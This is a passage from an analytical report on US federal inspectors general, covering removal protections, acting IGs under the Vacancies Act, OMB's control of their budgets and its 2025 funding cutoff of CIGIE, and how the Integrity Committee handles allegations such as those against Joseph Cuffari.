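| Notice and reasons | IGs of Cabinet departments | Constitutionality undecided; Reyes refused to enforce it by reinstatement |
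| Remedy afterwards | Officials who win in court | Back pay awarded to Comey; undecided for the eight IGs |

Tenure is the strongest protection an overseer can have, but it is also the one Congress can now offer to the fewest people. The limits on what Congress can offer come from Article II of the Constitution, which governs the federal executive branch, so they would not stop a law or a contract from giving tenure to a private company's auditor.

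*Slaughter* may also weaken protections for IGs whom it doesn't directly affect. Removing the IG of the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, requires a two-thirds vote of the commissioners, which was a stronger safeguard when the President seemed unable to dismiss them freely. If he can now dismiss commissioners at will, he can get rid of those who refuse to remove the IG and wait for the rest, or their successors, to agree. The Postal Service's IG faces a similar risk, although the President would need to win over members of two separate bodies, which would take much longer.

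The requirement that a President notify Congress before removing an inspector general (IG) may well survive in some form, but *Storch* shows that it offers little protection when a President ignores it. It works by exposing the President to embarrassment in front of Congress. If Congress doesn't object, the IG may remain out of office even after a court finds the breach "obvious".

A remedy after dismissal is the easiest protection to defend constitutionally, because it need not force the President to work with anyone. Furman reinstated Comey only on paper, from her dismissal until 20 December 2025, when, he inferred, she took another job. She received pay for that period and a clean employment record, but the Justice Department did not have to take her back.

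The eight IGs could ask for something similar, but the amount would depend on how Reyes understands the breach. If they lost only the notice period, each would be owed about a month's pay. If their removals had no legal effect, as they claim, each would be owed about 18 months' pay by late July 2026, or less if a confirmed successor's arrival ended their entitlement. Either way, the money would come from public funds, not the President, so it would do more to compensate the IGs than to deter the next removal.

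## What happens when the post is empty or filled by an acting official?

When an IG leaves, an acting IG runs the office until a successor arrives. An acting IG can audit, investigate and issue subpoenas just as a confirmed IG can, but is easier to replace and may want the permanent job. Both are reasons to go easy on the agency.

These temporary arrangements can last for years. The State Department had no permanent IG for more than five and a half years, and by August 2025 the Treasury had gone without one for over six.

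### How the Vacancies Act works

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, or Vacancies Act, governs temporary service in posts that require Senate confirmation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2022), the "first assistant" to the post, normally the deputy, takes over automatically. The President may instead choose a senior official from the same agency or someone the Senate has confirmed for another post. Under the section of the US Code reprinted by PolicyRisk, a senior official must have worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy, at or above the top grade of the ordinary civil-service pay scale.

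An acting official can usually serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. GAO's *Department of Defense, Office of Inspector General* (2022) explains that the official can also serve while the Senate considers a first or second nomination, and for another 210 days if either fails. The Act allows extra time when a new president takes office.

For most posts, an acting official who stays past the time limit has no legal power to act. IGs' offices are exempt from that penalty, as GAO noted in a 2018 study of vacancies. When the time runs out, the person in charge loses the title of acting IG but can keep doing the work.

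This happened at the Justice Department. The IG post fell vacant in late June 2025, so the 210 days ran out in January 2026. Don Berthiaume, a career IG employee, had become acting IG in October and had served for only about three months. Trump later nominated him for the permanent job, according to Government Executive (2026). The June 2026 organisation chart from the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2026) lists the IG and deputy IG posts as vacant, with an assistant IG "performing the duties of the Inspector General".

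The exemption keeps an office's audits and subpoenas valid during a long vacancy, but it also removes one reason for a president to fill the post quickly. The law's 210-day limit applies to acting service, and the vacancy can last indefinitely. The Washington Times (2015) mistakenly reported that the posts could stay vacant for only 210 days.

The Vacancies Act doesn't cover IGs whom agency heads appoint. Each of those agencies follows its own rules for choosing an acting IG.

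### What Congress changed after 2020

In 2022, after Howard Elliott's double role at the Transportation Department, Congress limited who may serve as acting IG at Cabinet departments and larger agencies. The Congressional Research Service describes the new procedure:

1. The IG names a first assistant in writing from the IG's own staff, and that person takes over automatically if the post becomes vacant. If the IG hasn't named anyone, the principal deputy takes over.
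2. The President may choose someone else, but only a person who has worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the vacancy and meets certain other conditions.
3. The President must give Congress 30 days' written notice before making that choice.

An IG can therefore choose who will take over after a removal, and that person should have at least a month in charge. This makes it harder for a president to stop an inquiry by removing the IG.

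The new rules would have kept Elliott from serving as acting IG. They would probably still have let Trump replace Glenn Fine at the Defense Department with the EPA's IG, who already worked in the IG community, but Congress would have had a month's warning.

The 90-day qualifying period is also short enough that a president could place a political ally in an IG's office, wait three months, remove the IG and then choose the ally as acting IG. The Trump administration has already placed allies in some of these offices.

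The notice rule may not have worked for René Rocque, the Education Department's acting IG. Public Citizen points out that Trump removed her on 4 June 2025, less than two weeks after she complained that the department was obstructing her office. To choose her successor lawfully, he had to notify Congress by 5 May, before her complaint. Unless he had already planned the change, he probably did not give the required notice.

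Congress also tried to speed up nominations, though the law doesn't force the President to make one. If he has not nominated anyone within 210 days, he must give congressional committees his reasons and a target date within the next 30 days, according to PolicyRisk's *§3349e Presidential Explanation of Failure to Nominate an Inspector General* (2026). He must do so again by 1 June each year until he nominates someone.

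### How long posts stay empty

In its 2018 study, GAO found that 53 of the 64 offices under the IG Act had lacked a permanent IG at some point during fiscal years 2007 to 2016. Of the 32 offices with presidentially appointed IGs, 20 had gaps totalling more than a year, including 11 with gaps totalling more than three years. Agency heads appoint the IGs at the other 32 offices without needing the Senate's consent, and they generally filled posts faster. Only 12 of those offices had gaps totalling more than a year.

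The longest unbroken vacancy was at the State Department, from 16 January 2008 to 30 September 2013. Presidents were responsible for almost all of it, because George W. Bush nominated no replacement and Barack Obama did not nominate one until 27 June 2013. The Senate confirmed Obama's nominee less than three months later.

At the Interior Department, both the President and the Senate were slow. The IG post became vacant in January 2012, and Obama waited until June 2015 to nominate the acting IG. A Senate committee held a hearing that October, but the Senate had neither confirmed nor rejected her when the nomination expired in January 2017. GAO also cites research that found about 24% of IG nominations failed between 1981 and 2014.

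Inspector general posts have stayed vacant for long periods under presidents of both parties. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns against government waste and misconduct, calculated that the average vacancy lasted 453 days under Bill Clinton and 280 under George W. Bush. The average had reached 613 days under Barack Obama by June 2015, according to The Washington Times.

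Even so, the number of vacancies in Trump's second term was exceptional. *Length of Time IG Position Vacant*, an official list from about mid-August 2025, includes 36 posts. Fourteen had been vacant since the night of the January removals, but another 14 were already vacant when Trump took office. The President nominates the IGs for 28 of the 36 posts, and he had not named anyone for 20 of those. CREW counted 29 vacancies at the end of the year, including 55% of the presidentially appointed posts.

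| Date | Vacant posts | Presidentially appointed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 6 | 3 | GAO |
| September 2017 | 12 | 10 | GAO |
| Mid-August 2025 | 36 | 28 | *Length of Time IG Position Vacant* |
| End of 2025 | 29 | 21 | CREW |

The counts cover slightly different sets of offices (GAO left out the CIA's IG, for example), but that cannot account for a rise from 12 to 36.

In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still called vacancies "persistently high", and partly blamed the pace of nominations and Senate action. NOTUS reported that the State Department, the EPA and USAID had no confirmed IG that month. The General Services Administration also had none when GSA OIG (2026) published its July organisation chart, about three years after the post became vacant. More encouragingly, Government Executive reported in May that Trump's latest nominees generally had experience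 in an IG's office.

### Why an acting IG might avoid offence

An acting IG who wants the permanent job is in effect auditing a prospective employer. Even where the White House chooses the nominee, the agency head may influence the decision. One permanent IG told GAO that agency heads should no longer interview candidates before the White House chooses one.

Another IG told GAO that agency heads can delay filling the post because an acting IG is easier to control. This motive is plausible, but the IG gave no example. Even an acting IG who doesn't want promotion can lose the temporary post. Trump replaced acting IGs at five agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

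"Acting IGs are just never as effective," Danielle Brian, then POGO's director, told The Washington Times (2017). She thought they kept their heads down. GAO's surveys give a more mixed picture:

- Of the 49 permanent IGs who answered, 13 thought acting IGs were inherently less independent and 30 did not. When GAO asked whether acting IGs *appeared* less independent, the numbers reversed, with 30 answering yes and 13 no.
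- Eight of nine acting IGs thought their temporary status posed no threat to their independence.
- GAO also surveyed a sample of staff from offices that had spent more than a year under an acting IG. It estimated that 16% of the staff considered acting IGs inherently less independent, while 52% did not.

The acting IGs were judging themselves, so their answers are the weakest evidence. GAO also surveyed only acting IGs from offices with vacancies of more than a year, which probably left out some whom a president or agency head had quickly replaced. The staff had less reason to defend acting IGs. Almost a quarter of them thought that having an acting IG had delayed reports or made it harder to examine high-risk subjects, but more saw no effect.

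Whether an acting IG wants a further appointment seems to matter more than acting status itself. One employee recalled an acting IG who avoided anything controversial while seeking the nomination. Another worked for an acting IG who had no interest in a further political appointment, and thought the office got more done than under the permanent IGs before and after. Some acting IGs told GAO that they had publicly ruled themselves out of the permanent job to protect their independence.

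One permanent IG suggested making every acting IG ineligible for the permanent post. That would remove the conflict of interest but also exclude some of the best-qualified candidates. Two of the nine acting IGs in GAO's survey had since become permanent IGs. Another IG proposed a less drastic reform, announcing whether the acting IG is a candidate so that Congress can read the office's reports with that in mind.

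Critics sometimes blame particular failures on vacancies. The State Department had no permanent IG throughout Hillary Clinton's tenure as Secretary, which led some people to ask whether one would have prevented the controversy over her emails. Nobody can know whether a permanent IG would have spotted the problem.

Senator Ron Johnson argued in 2015 that a patient at a veterans' medical facility in Tomah, Wisconsin, would have gone elsewhere, and not died of neglect, if the IG's office had published a report on the facility's problems. The problem he described is also hard to attribute to acting leadership, because a confirmed IG can keep findings from the public too, as Cheryl Mason did when she later cut whole sections from a report at the same department.

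### Caretakers and career deputies

There is better evidence that acting IGs put off long-term decisions. Two acting IGs told GAO they hesitated to reorganise an office when a new IG might reverse the changes. Nineteen employees described problems with strategic planning, and an estimated 36% of staff thought having an acting IG had hurt morale. A permanent IG recalled that, before the post was filled, people at the agency had felt little need to pay attention to the office's recommendations.

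Some acting IGs also had less authority in practice. One needed special permission from the agency to approve certain promotions and hires. This threatens independence more directly than an acting IG's ambition does, because an agency that controls whom an IG can promote has influence over the whole office.

A career deputy has advantages too. Thirteen employees praised acting IGs who came from within the office and already understood its work, and twelve described higher morale. Members of Congress who urged the President to fill IG vacancies acknowledged that many acting IGs had "served admirably", according to FEDmanager's *Members of Congress Urge President to Fill IG Vacancies*.

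Some acting IGs have also confronted powerful officials, as Charles Sheehan did at the EPA and Rocque did at the Education Department. Joe Allen was reportedly about to do the same at the Federal Housing Finance Agency when Trump removed him. But what happened to Rocque and Allen gives other acting IGs a reason to be timid.

### Acting leadership or too few staff?

Vacancies often coincide with shortages of staff or money, which makes it hard to tell how much difference a permanent IG would have made. The US International Trade Commission had no permanent IG for more than three years, until December 2009. GAO found that the vacancy had contributed significantly to the office's limited oversight of the commission, but so had inadequate staff and funding.

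The Treasury offers a better test. Its investigative output has fallen by more than half, but its IG post had been vacant since mid-2019, including during the earlier years that the Partnership for Public Service used for comparison. Acting leadership therefore cannot explain the fall, and staff cuts are a much better explanation.

This comparison doesn't rule out harm from the vacancy, since the office might have produced more, or chosen harder subjects, with a permanent IG throughout. But confirming an IG at the Treasury would not by itself replace the missing investigators.

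## Who controls an inspector general's money?

Congress decides how much money most IGs get, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, prepares the President's proposal beforehand and releases the money afterwards. OMB can therefore weaken an IG's office without anyone removing the IG.

### How a budget request reaches Congress

By law, federal officials can send a funding request directly to Congress only when the House or the Senate asks for one (Budget Counsel, 2016). Otherwise the request goes through the President, who may change it (OpenJurist, *31 USC 1108*).

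Under those rules alone, OMB could cut an IG's request and Congress might see only the lower figure. The Inspector General Reform Act of 2008 made the President show both. The procedure is now in section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code:

1. The IG sends the agency head an estimate of what the office needs for the year, including training and a contribution to CIGIE, the council of IGs.
2. The agency head sends the President a proposed budget, with a total for the IG's office and any comments from the IG.
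3. The President sends Congress a budget that gives the IG's original estimate as well as the President's own figure. If the IG concludes that the President's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work, the budget must include the IG's comments.

The agency head and the President may each propose less than the IG asked for, but they must disclose the difference. The law sets no minimum budget. It also doesn't define "substantially inhibit", so each IG has to decide whether a cut is bad enough to justify a public complaint about the President's budget.

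After Congress provides the money, OMB must still "apportion" it, which means authorising the agency to spend it, often a few months' worth at a time. The 2008 Act gave IGs no special protection at that stage.

### The Transportation Department's request

The Transportation Department's IG office asked for $127.2 million for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The department forwarded the full request to OMB, which allowed only $116.5 million, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025). Congress then provided $113.0 million, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Estimates*.

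| Stage | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| IG's request to the department | $127.2 million | $116.5 million |
| Request that reached OMB | $127.2 million | $116.5 million |
| President's request to Congress | $116.5 million | $104.8 million |
| Appropriation | $113.0 million | Undecided in early December 2026 |

In fiscal year 2026 the office received 11% less than it had requested. OMB made most of that cut, but Congress cut more than the President had proposed. The appropriation became law on 3 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transportation, Housing and Urban Development, and Related Agencies (THUD) Appropriations for FY2026*, so the office did not know its budget until four months into the fiscal year.

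The IG's own request for 2027 fell by $10.7 million from the year before, to almost exactly the amount OMB had allowed for 2026. The office may have needed less, or it may have asked for what it thought it could get. In the second case, the 2008 procedure is less useful than it looks, because Congress compares the President's figure with an estimate the IG has already reduced.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General did not complain about the funding the President proposed for it for 2026, which matched its existing funding. For 2027 the President proposed less than the office's existing funding, and the office told Congress that this amount "would substantially inhibit" its work. The office expected to have 340 staff on its regular budget, down from 388 in 2025. The number of audits it planned to start over 24 months had fallen from 94 to 65 in a year.

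The complaint had no visible effect in the House, where the Appropriations Committee proposed $105 million, in line with the President's figure, and said this would give the office "the tools it needs".

The final amount depends on a wider dispute over spending. By late November 2026 the House had passed only three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The law firm's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that a stopgap law was keeping most funding at 2026 levels until 11 December, and that OMB was preparing for another lasting until 31 March. While Congress fails to agree, the office probably gets more money than either the President or the House committee wanted.

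### Cuts at other offices

The President's 2027 budget would give the average Cabinet department's IG 12% less than in 2024, according to *Weakening the watchdogs*, Piper's analysis for the Partnership for Public Service. The proposed cuts reach 28% at the Interior and Justice Departments but are only 2% at Health and Human Services and 6% at Defense. Piper puts the Transportation IG's cut at 13%, apparently measured against 2024 funding. The proposed amount is 10% less than that IG requested.

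The evidence that Trump was rewarding IGs he had chosen is weak. Piper observes that he had recently appointed the IGs of Health and Human Services and Defense, but the State Department's IG office faced a cut of only 4% even though it had no confirmed IG. The office of Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security IG whom Trump appointed in his first term, would lose 85 staff and nearly $22 million, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*.

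For-cause protection doesn't keep an IG's budget safe either. According to the Postal Times, the Postal Service's IG asked for $280.4 million and the President proposed $241.5 million. That 13.9% cut is larger than the one at Transportation.

Congress has often resisted such proposals. Piper reports that it has not let average funding for Cabinet IG offices fall since 2024, though Transportation's office did lose money. Those offices still lost staff. The administration can lay people off, pay them to leave or keep posts empty while the appropriation stays the same, which leaves fewer people to carry out audits.

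### How OMB cut off the council of inspectors general

OMB used its power most directly against CIGIE, which hosts many IGs' websites. On 26 September 2025, OMB told CIGIE that it would not apportion the council's money for the fiscal year starting on 1 October, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

IGs fund most of the council's work from their own budgets, through an account whose money doesn't expire at the end of the year. Transportation's IG, for instance, had set aside $466,000. Tammy Hull, the Postal Service's IG and the council's acting chair, told lawmakers that OMB was withholding the funds "despite funds currently being available", according to Agri-Pulse's *Federal inspector general websites go dark as watchdog agency loses funds*.

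OMB's public explanation was that IGs had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public", as quoted in Raw Story's *Republican duo 'urgently requesting an explanation' for White House move*. In private, its staff told senators that the decision might be part of a review of the council's activities. Either could be a reason to ask Congress to reform or abolish the council, but neither explains why OMB could stop it from spending money that Congress had allowed it to spend.

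On 1 October most of the IG websites that the council hosts went offline, including the Justice Department IG's. Visitors saw a notice that the sites were down because of "a lack of apportionment of funds", according to POGO's *The Administration's Latest Attack on Oversight*. Two senior House Democrats, Garcia and Raskin (2025), told OMB that 28 IG offices relied on the council's systems. The public lost access to those offices' reports and to the links that whistleblowers use to file complaints. Some offices posted phone numbers and alternative complaint forms on social media, Defense One (2025) reported.

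OMB's decision took the websites down, not the government shutdown that began the same day. A shutdown stops agencies whose annual funding has run out, and the council's account did not depend on annual funding.

Senators from both parties objected. Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, the Republicans who chaired the Appropriations and Judiciary Committees, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought, on 29 September. Collins and Grassley (2025) asked who had made the decision, what legal authority OMB was relying on, and why OMB could not review the council while it stayed open. Maria Cantwell, a senior Democrat, wrote a week later and called the withholding illegal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Trump Administration Restores Vital Whistleblower Resources After Pressure From Cantwell*.

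OMB gave way in two stages:

- Within days of the Republicans' letter, it released $5 million for the council's committee on pandemic spending, enough to last until the end of December, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *OMB Releases $5 Million for PRAC Following Push by Grassley, Collins*.
- In November, after the shutdown ended, it released $4,287,000 for the council itself. That money was to last until 30 January 2026, while OMB carried out its review, according to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *OMB Releases Nearly $4.3 Million for CIGIE Following Push by Grassley, Collins*.

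Pressure from the President's own party probably mattered most, since the first release came so soon after the Republicans' letter and before Cantwell had written. But such pressure is a fragile safeguard. Collins chaired the committee that writes the spending bills, and she and Grassley had championed the 2008 Act that created the council, yet the council still went more than six weeks without its money and then got only enough for a few months.

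In July 2026, House Republicans introduced a bill to abolish CIGIE, the inspectors general's council. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*, reports that supporters cited GAO's criticism of how the council handles complaints against IGs. The House Oversight Committee approved the bill in September. The bill would give the White House authority to oversee IGs, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Democratic-controlled Congress meets in January 2027.

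During the 2025 dispute, Rosa DeLauro, a senior House Democrat, called instead for exempting IGs' funding from OMB's control and giving OMB its own IG, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council*. She is now in line to chair the House Appropriations Committee, but a President could veto a law making these changes.

### Would a fixed share of the budget be safer?

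Another way to protect an IG is to set the office's budget as a share of a larger sum, so that nobody has to propose an amount each year. The New Orleans city charter guarantees the IG's office a minimum share of the city's general fund, and changing the charter takes a public vote. A mayor who dislikes the IG's reports therefore can't cut the office's budget below that share.

Congress would find it harder to make such a promise because it can override its own laws in the next spending bill, whereas a city council must follow its charter. A federal formula would still put political pressure on Congress.

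The choice of the larger sum also matters. A fixed share of the department's budget would have helped the IG at Homeland Security, because the President proposed to increase that budget by 5.7% while cutting the IG's. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told FedScoop that the IG's budget should grow in proportion to the department's.

The same rule would have meant a deeper cut for the Department of Transportation's IG than the President proposed. He proposed to cut the department's funding from $148.5 billion to $113.9 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026). The IG's office had $117 million in 2026, including about $4 million of infrastructure money. If its share of the department's funding had stayed the same, it would have received about $90 million for 2027, compared with the $104.8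 million he proposed.

The department's budget fell mostly because a multi-year infrastructure programme ended. Auditors often examine money after an agency has spent it, so an IG may be busiest just as the department's budget falls. A formula based on average spending over several years would match the IG's workload better, and a minimum dollar amount would protect the office from a sudden drop in funding.

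The IG websites went down in October 2025 because OMB would not let the council spend money it already had, so a funding formula would not have kept them running. An IG also needs a guarantee that its money becomes available on the first day of the fiscal year without OMB's approval. The same problem could arise at an AI developer that promised its audit unit a generous budget but let the chief executive approve each payment.

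## Who checks the inspectors general?

Inspectors general (IGs) mostly check one another. Every few years, another IG's office reviews the procedures of each IG's audit office. A six-member committee that includes four IGs handles allegations against individual IGs. Both checks operate within CIGIE, the council federal IGs belong to, but neither the council nor the committee can discipline an IG.

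### The council

CIGIE is an independent body within the executive branch. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency*, its members are the IGs themselves and six other officials, including senior people from the FBI, the Office of Government Ethics and OMB.

The council has two chairs. The executive chair, who presides over meetings, is a White House official, OMB's deputy director for management. The members elect an IG to a two-year term as the other chair, who runs the council's work. By July 2026 the elected chair was Cheryl Mason, the VA's IG, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). Mason recently advised the VA Secretary she now oversees.

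CIGIE writes professional standards, trains staff, mediates disputes between IG offices and suggests candidates for vacant IG posts. A section of the U.S. Code requires its members to follow CIGIE's standards unless these conflict with the law or with GAO's audit standards, but the section sets no penalty for an IG who ignores them.

### Peer review

Under GAO's auditing standards, an IG's audit office needs an outside review about every three years. Reviewers from another IG's office check whether its quality controls are sound, then examine a sample of its audits to see whether staff followed those controls. They rate the office "pass", "pass with deficiencies" or "fail".

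Passing a peer review means that an office has sound procedures and generally follows them, but not that it examines the right things. An IG who audited only travel claims could pass every time by documenting each audit perfectly. Peer review is therefore better at catching careless work than at catching an IG who avoids contentious subjects.

Investigations have their own peer reviews, which test an office's policies and procedures against CIGIE's standards. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) describes a case where this check did not work as intended. The Integrity Committee, which handles allegations against IGs, borrows investigators from IG offices and relies on peer review to make sure their work is good enough. An office is supposed to tell the committee if peer reviewers select one of these inquiries for review, but the committee's lawyer told GAO that this had never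 happened. The committee also had no process for reading the offices' peer review results.

Inspectors general who review each other's offices have an obvious reason to be lenient, since the office they review may later review theirs. But they also know the work better than most outsiders would, and they have a reason to be strict because a bad office embarrasses the rest. Peer reviewers probably find it easier to criticise missing paperwork than to tell a fellow IG that she has been avoiding a programme the Secretary favours, and they aren't asked to do the latter.

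### The Integrity Committee

The Integrity Committee investigates noncriminal misconduct, such as abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or conduct that undermines an IG's independence. It covers IGs, their senior staff and the two top officials of the Office of Special Counsel, an agency that protects federal whistleblowers.

CIGIE's Integrity Committee has six members. Four are IGs appointed by CIGIE's elected chair, and the other two come from the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics. The committee chooses one of the four IGs as its own chair.

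A complaint goes through five steps:

1. Anyone can complain online or by email. A programme manager sets aside complaints that are frivolous or concern people outside the committee's remit.
2. Representatives of the Justice Department, the Office of Special Counsel and the committee have seven days to decide who should handle the complaint. The Justice Department takes criminal allegations.
3. The committee has 30 days to decide whether to investigate. It can take another 30 if it explains the delay to Congress.
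4. The committee's chair has 150 days to complete the investigation, normally using another IG's staff. If it takes longer, the chair must brief Congress every 30 days.
5. The committee has 30 days to send its report and recommendations to the President or agency head, whichever appointed the IG, and to Congress.

The whole process should take at most 217 days without extensions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Inspectors General* (2023).

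Very few complaints get that far. GAO counted 16,245 complaints from October 2020 to March 2025. The programme manager passed on 460, about 3%, and the committee completed 15 investigations in the same period. The share was similar from October 2025 to March 2026, when the committee received 1,508 complaints and referred 41 for review, according to CREW, though the committee was closed for 48 days of that half-year because OMB refused to release CIGIE's money.

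These numbers don't show that the committee shields fellow inspectors general, because a public inbox attracts many complaints about other people and other problems. But one person does the initial screening, so nobody can tell how many good complaints were lost. The committee's standards require a lawyer to check each complaint that the programme manager considers frivolous. According to the lawyer, the committee's chair dropped that check in January 2021, but the committee never changed the written rule.

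The investigations are also slow. The five that GAO examined took between 427 and 1,246 days, or almost three and a half years for the longest. Five cases can't represent all 15, but none came close to 150 days.

Officials blamed a shortage of IG offices willing to investigate their colleagues and treat the work as a priority. The committee has three full-time staff and one lawyer on loan, and it has little control over the investigators it borrows. In the five cases, the investigators failed to send 37 of 90 monthly progress reports, and the files contained no evidence that anyone had checked their independence.

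The Integrity Committee's chair, quoted by CREW, says staff cuts at IG offices have since made the delays worse. The IG offices at the Defense and Agriculture Departments avoid some of these problems by using their own specially trained investigators for cases against senior officials. The Integrity Committee could do the same with a larger budget.

### Is the committee too lenient?

GAO's five cases offer some evidence on whether IGs can judge one another strictly. In two, the committee cleared someone whom the borrowed investigators had found at fault. In one of those two, the investigators had concluded that an official lacked candour. The committee attributed the official's answers to the four years between the events and the investigation, but its final report did not address the disagreement. In the other, the committee gave no reason for rejecting findings of abuse of authority and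 inappropriate conduct.

In a third case, the committee was harsher than the investigators, who had upheld one part of an allegation and rejected most of the rest. The committee presented the upheld part as the whole allegation and declared it fully substantiated.

This looks more like poor explanation than favouritism. It still matters, because the President or agency head who receives a report has to decide whether to end someone's career. Officials who want to ignore the committee and IGs who want to keep their jobs can both point to the disagreement. CIGIE accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one that the committee explain such differences.

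Some of the committee's findings have had serious consequences for IGs. In 2021 Laura Wertheimer, the IG of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, resigned after the committee substantiated allegations that she and other senior leaders had mistreated staff. In 2023 the committee found that Roy Lavik, the long-serving IG of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had wrongly disclosed whistleblowers' identities. The commission told Congress it would suspend him from duty, according to the Congressional Research Service.

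### The case of Joseph Cuffari

Joseph Cuffari became the Homeland Security Department's IG in 2019, during Trump's first term. The main allegation against him was that he had retaliated against whistleblowers in his own office.

House Oversight Democrats (2022) released a 2013 memo by the Justice Department's IG office, where Cuffari had once been a special agent. The memo found that he "ran afoul" of ethics rules and other requirements in 2012.

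The committee's inquiry lasted years and seems to have begun in 2020, judging by its case number, 20-059, which appears in POGO's *President Biden Remove Inspector General Cuffari Before You Leave Office*. Cuffari fought it throughout and sued the committee. POGO's *A Watchdog’s War on Oversight* describes his long campaign to derail and discredit the investigations. The committee nevertheless sent him a draft report in early June 2024 and sent the White House its findings on 2 October.

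The Integrity Committee's 187-page report on Cuffari, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, upheld allegations of abuse of authority and substantial misconduct. The committee found that he gave misleading answers during his nomination about possible misconduct as a federal agent, according to Nextgov's *DHS IG committed ‘substantial misconduct,’ governmental watchdog finds* (2024). POGO's *DHS Watchdog Repeatedly Misled Congress, Federal Probe Finds* reports that he also spent $1.4 million on a "retaliatory investigation" of whistleblowers, slightly more than the committee's allocation for fiscal year 2025. The committee asked President Biden to take appropriate action, "up to and including removal".

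Cuffari's supporters say he inherited a badly run office and tried to clean it up. A few months after he arrived, his office referred three of its own senior employees to the Integrity Committee over allegations that included fraud, misconduct and retaliation, according to *Is This Unelected Panel Targeting Trump-Appointed Inspectors General?*, an article in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet.

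That defence deserves some weight, because a new IG who finds misconduct among senior staff should investigate it, and those staff may well call the investigation retaliation. But it doesn't rebut the finding about his nomination. The suggestion that the committee targets Trump's appointees is weaker. Gail Ennis, another Trump appointee, did resign during an inquiry in 2024, but Obama appointed Wertheimer. The committee completed only 15 investigations in four and a half years, so a count by party wouldn't prove much.

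The day after the committee reported, the senior Democrats on two House committees asked Biden to remove Cuffari (House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Raskin and Thompson Call for Removal of Inspector General Cuffari* (2024)). POGO had been asking him to do so since 2022. In December, Government Executive's *Despite critical report, Biden hasn’t taken disciplinary action against DHS watchdog* (2024) reported no sign that Biden would act, and he left office in January without removing Cuffari.

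Biden had more than three months, ample time to give notice, and he had already removed Martin Dickman that year. Perhaps he kept Cuffari because removing an IG who was auditing his immigration policies would have looked like an attempt to silence a critic. Trump then kept Cuffari too when he removed nearly all the other Cabinet IGs.

Cuffari's later work complicates the criticism of him. By February 2026 his office was auditing hiring by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), examining allegations that its officers had used excessive force, and making unannounced visits to detention centres, according to Federal News Network's *DHS IG auditing ICE hiring, use of biometric data* (2026).

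His March letter to Congress about the department's obstruction described at least 11 occasions when his staff could not get essential information, one of them in a criminal investigation, according to La Raza's *El DHS bloqueó investigaciones por abusos de ICE* (2026). He also objected that, as a condition of access to some systems, the department wanted him to reveal details of investigations to people who might be involved in them. The department replied that he had failed to provide necessary information and had acted in bad faith by going to Congress. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, confronted the Secretary, Kristi Noem, with the letter at a hearing.

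The 2024 findings still stand despite this. An IG can mistreat his staff and still be right that his department is hiding records. But the findings make it easier for the department to dismiss his complaints, which is another drawback of leaving the case unresolved.

### Who decides what happens to an inspector general

The committee cannot discipline anyone. Under the U.S. Code, it sends its report to the President or agency head "for resolution", with no deadline for a decision. The council's executive chair, the official from OMB, then reports what action the President or agency head took.

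Discipline therefore rests with the official whose agency the IG oversees. An IG who has been too lenient may keep his job even after a damning report on his conduct, because the person who could remove him benefits from the leniency. An aggressive IG may be removed without any finding of misconduct. The committee recommended action against Cuffari in October 2024, but he kept his job. Less than four months later, Trump removed other IGs without citing a finding against any of them.

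A report by the committee is still useful when someone does act against an inspector general. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission suspended its own inspector general, which would normally look suspicious because his job was to audit the agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that a completed report can help Congress judge whether such a decision threatens an inspector general's independence. Congress had no comparable report when President Trump fired inspectors general in January 2025.

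As introduced, the House bill to abolish CIGIE would also eliminate the Integrity Committee, according to CREW, and with it this source of evidence. In POGO's *Former Inspectors General CIGIE Letter* (2026), a group of former IGs urged Congress to reject the bill and strengthen the existing structure.

Congress could also give these investigations to GAO, an option that the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of the Inspector General Community* (2015) raised. GAO's staff don't belong to the IG community, so they would have less reason to be lenient. But the President would still decide what to do with the report. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't let any outside body remove a Cabinet department's IG over the President's objection. It could more easily require him to respond to each report in writing within 60 days and explain his reasons, so that he would at least have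 to defend keeping an IG like Cuffari.

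## Do inspectors general make agencies better?

In fiscal year 2025, IGs reported about $65.6 billion in potential savings on a combined budget of about $3.9 billion. That is a return of roughly $17 for every dollar, according to CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress*. Most of this is money IGs think agencies could save, and much of it never reaches the Treasury. These figures don't measure whether IGs make agencies better run. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in other countries.

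### What IGs count as savings

The total has three parts:

- *Questioned costs* ($22.1 billion in 2025) are payments that auditors challenge. Andrzejewski (2023), in *DoD had $292M in Questioned Costs in 2022*, explains that the spending may break funding rules, lack adequate documents or seem unreasonable.
- *Funds put to better use* ($22.9 billion) are sums an agency could save by following a recommendation, for example by cancelling a commitment it no longer needs.
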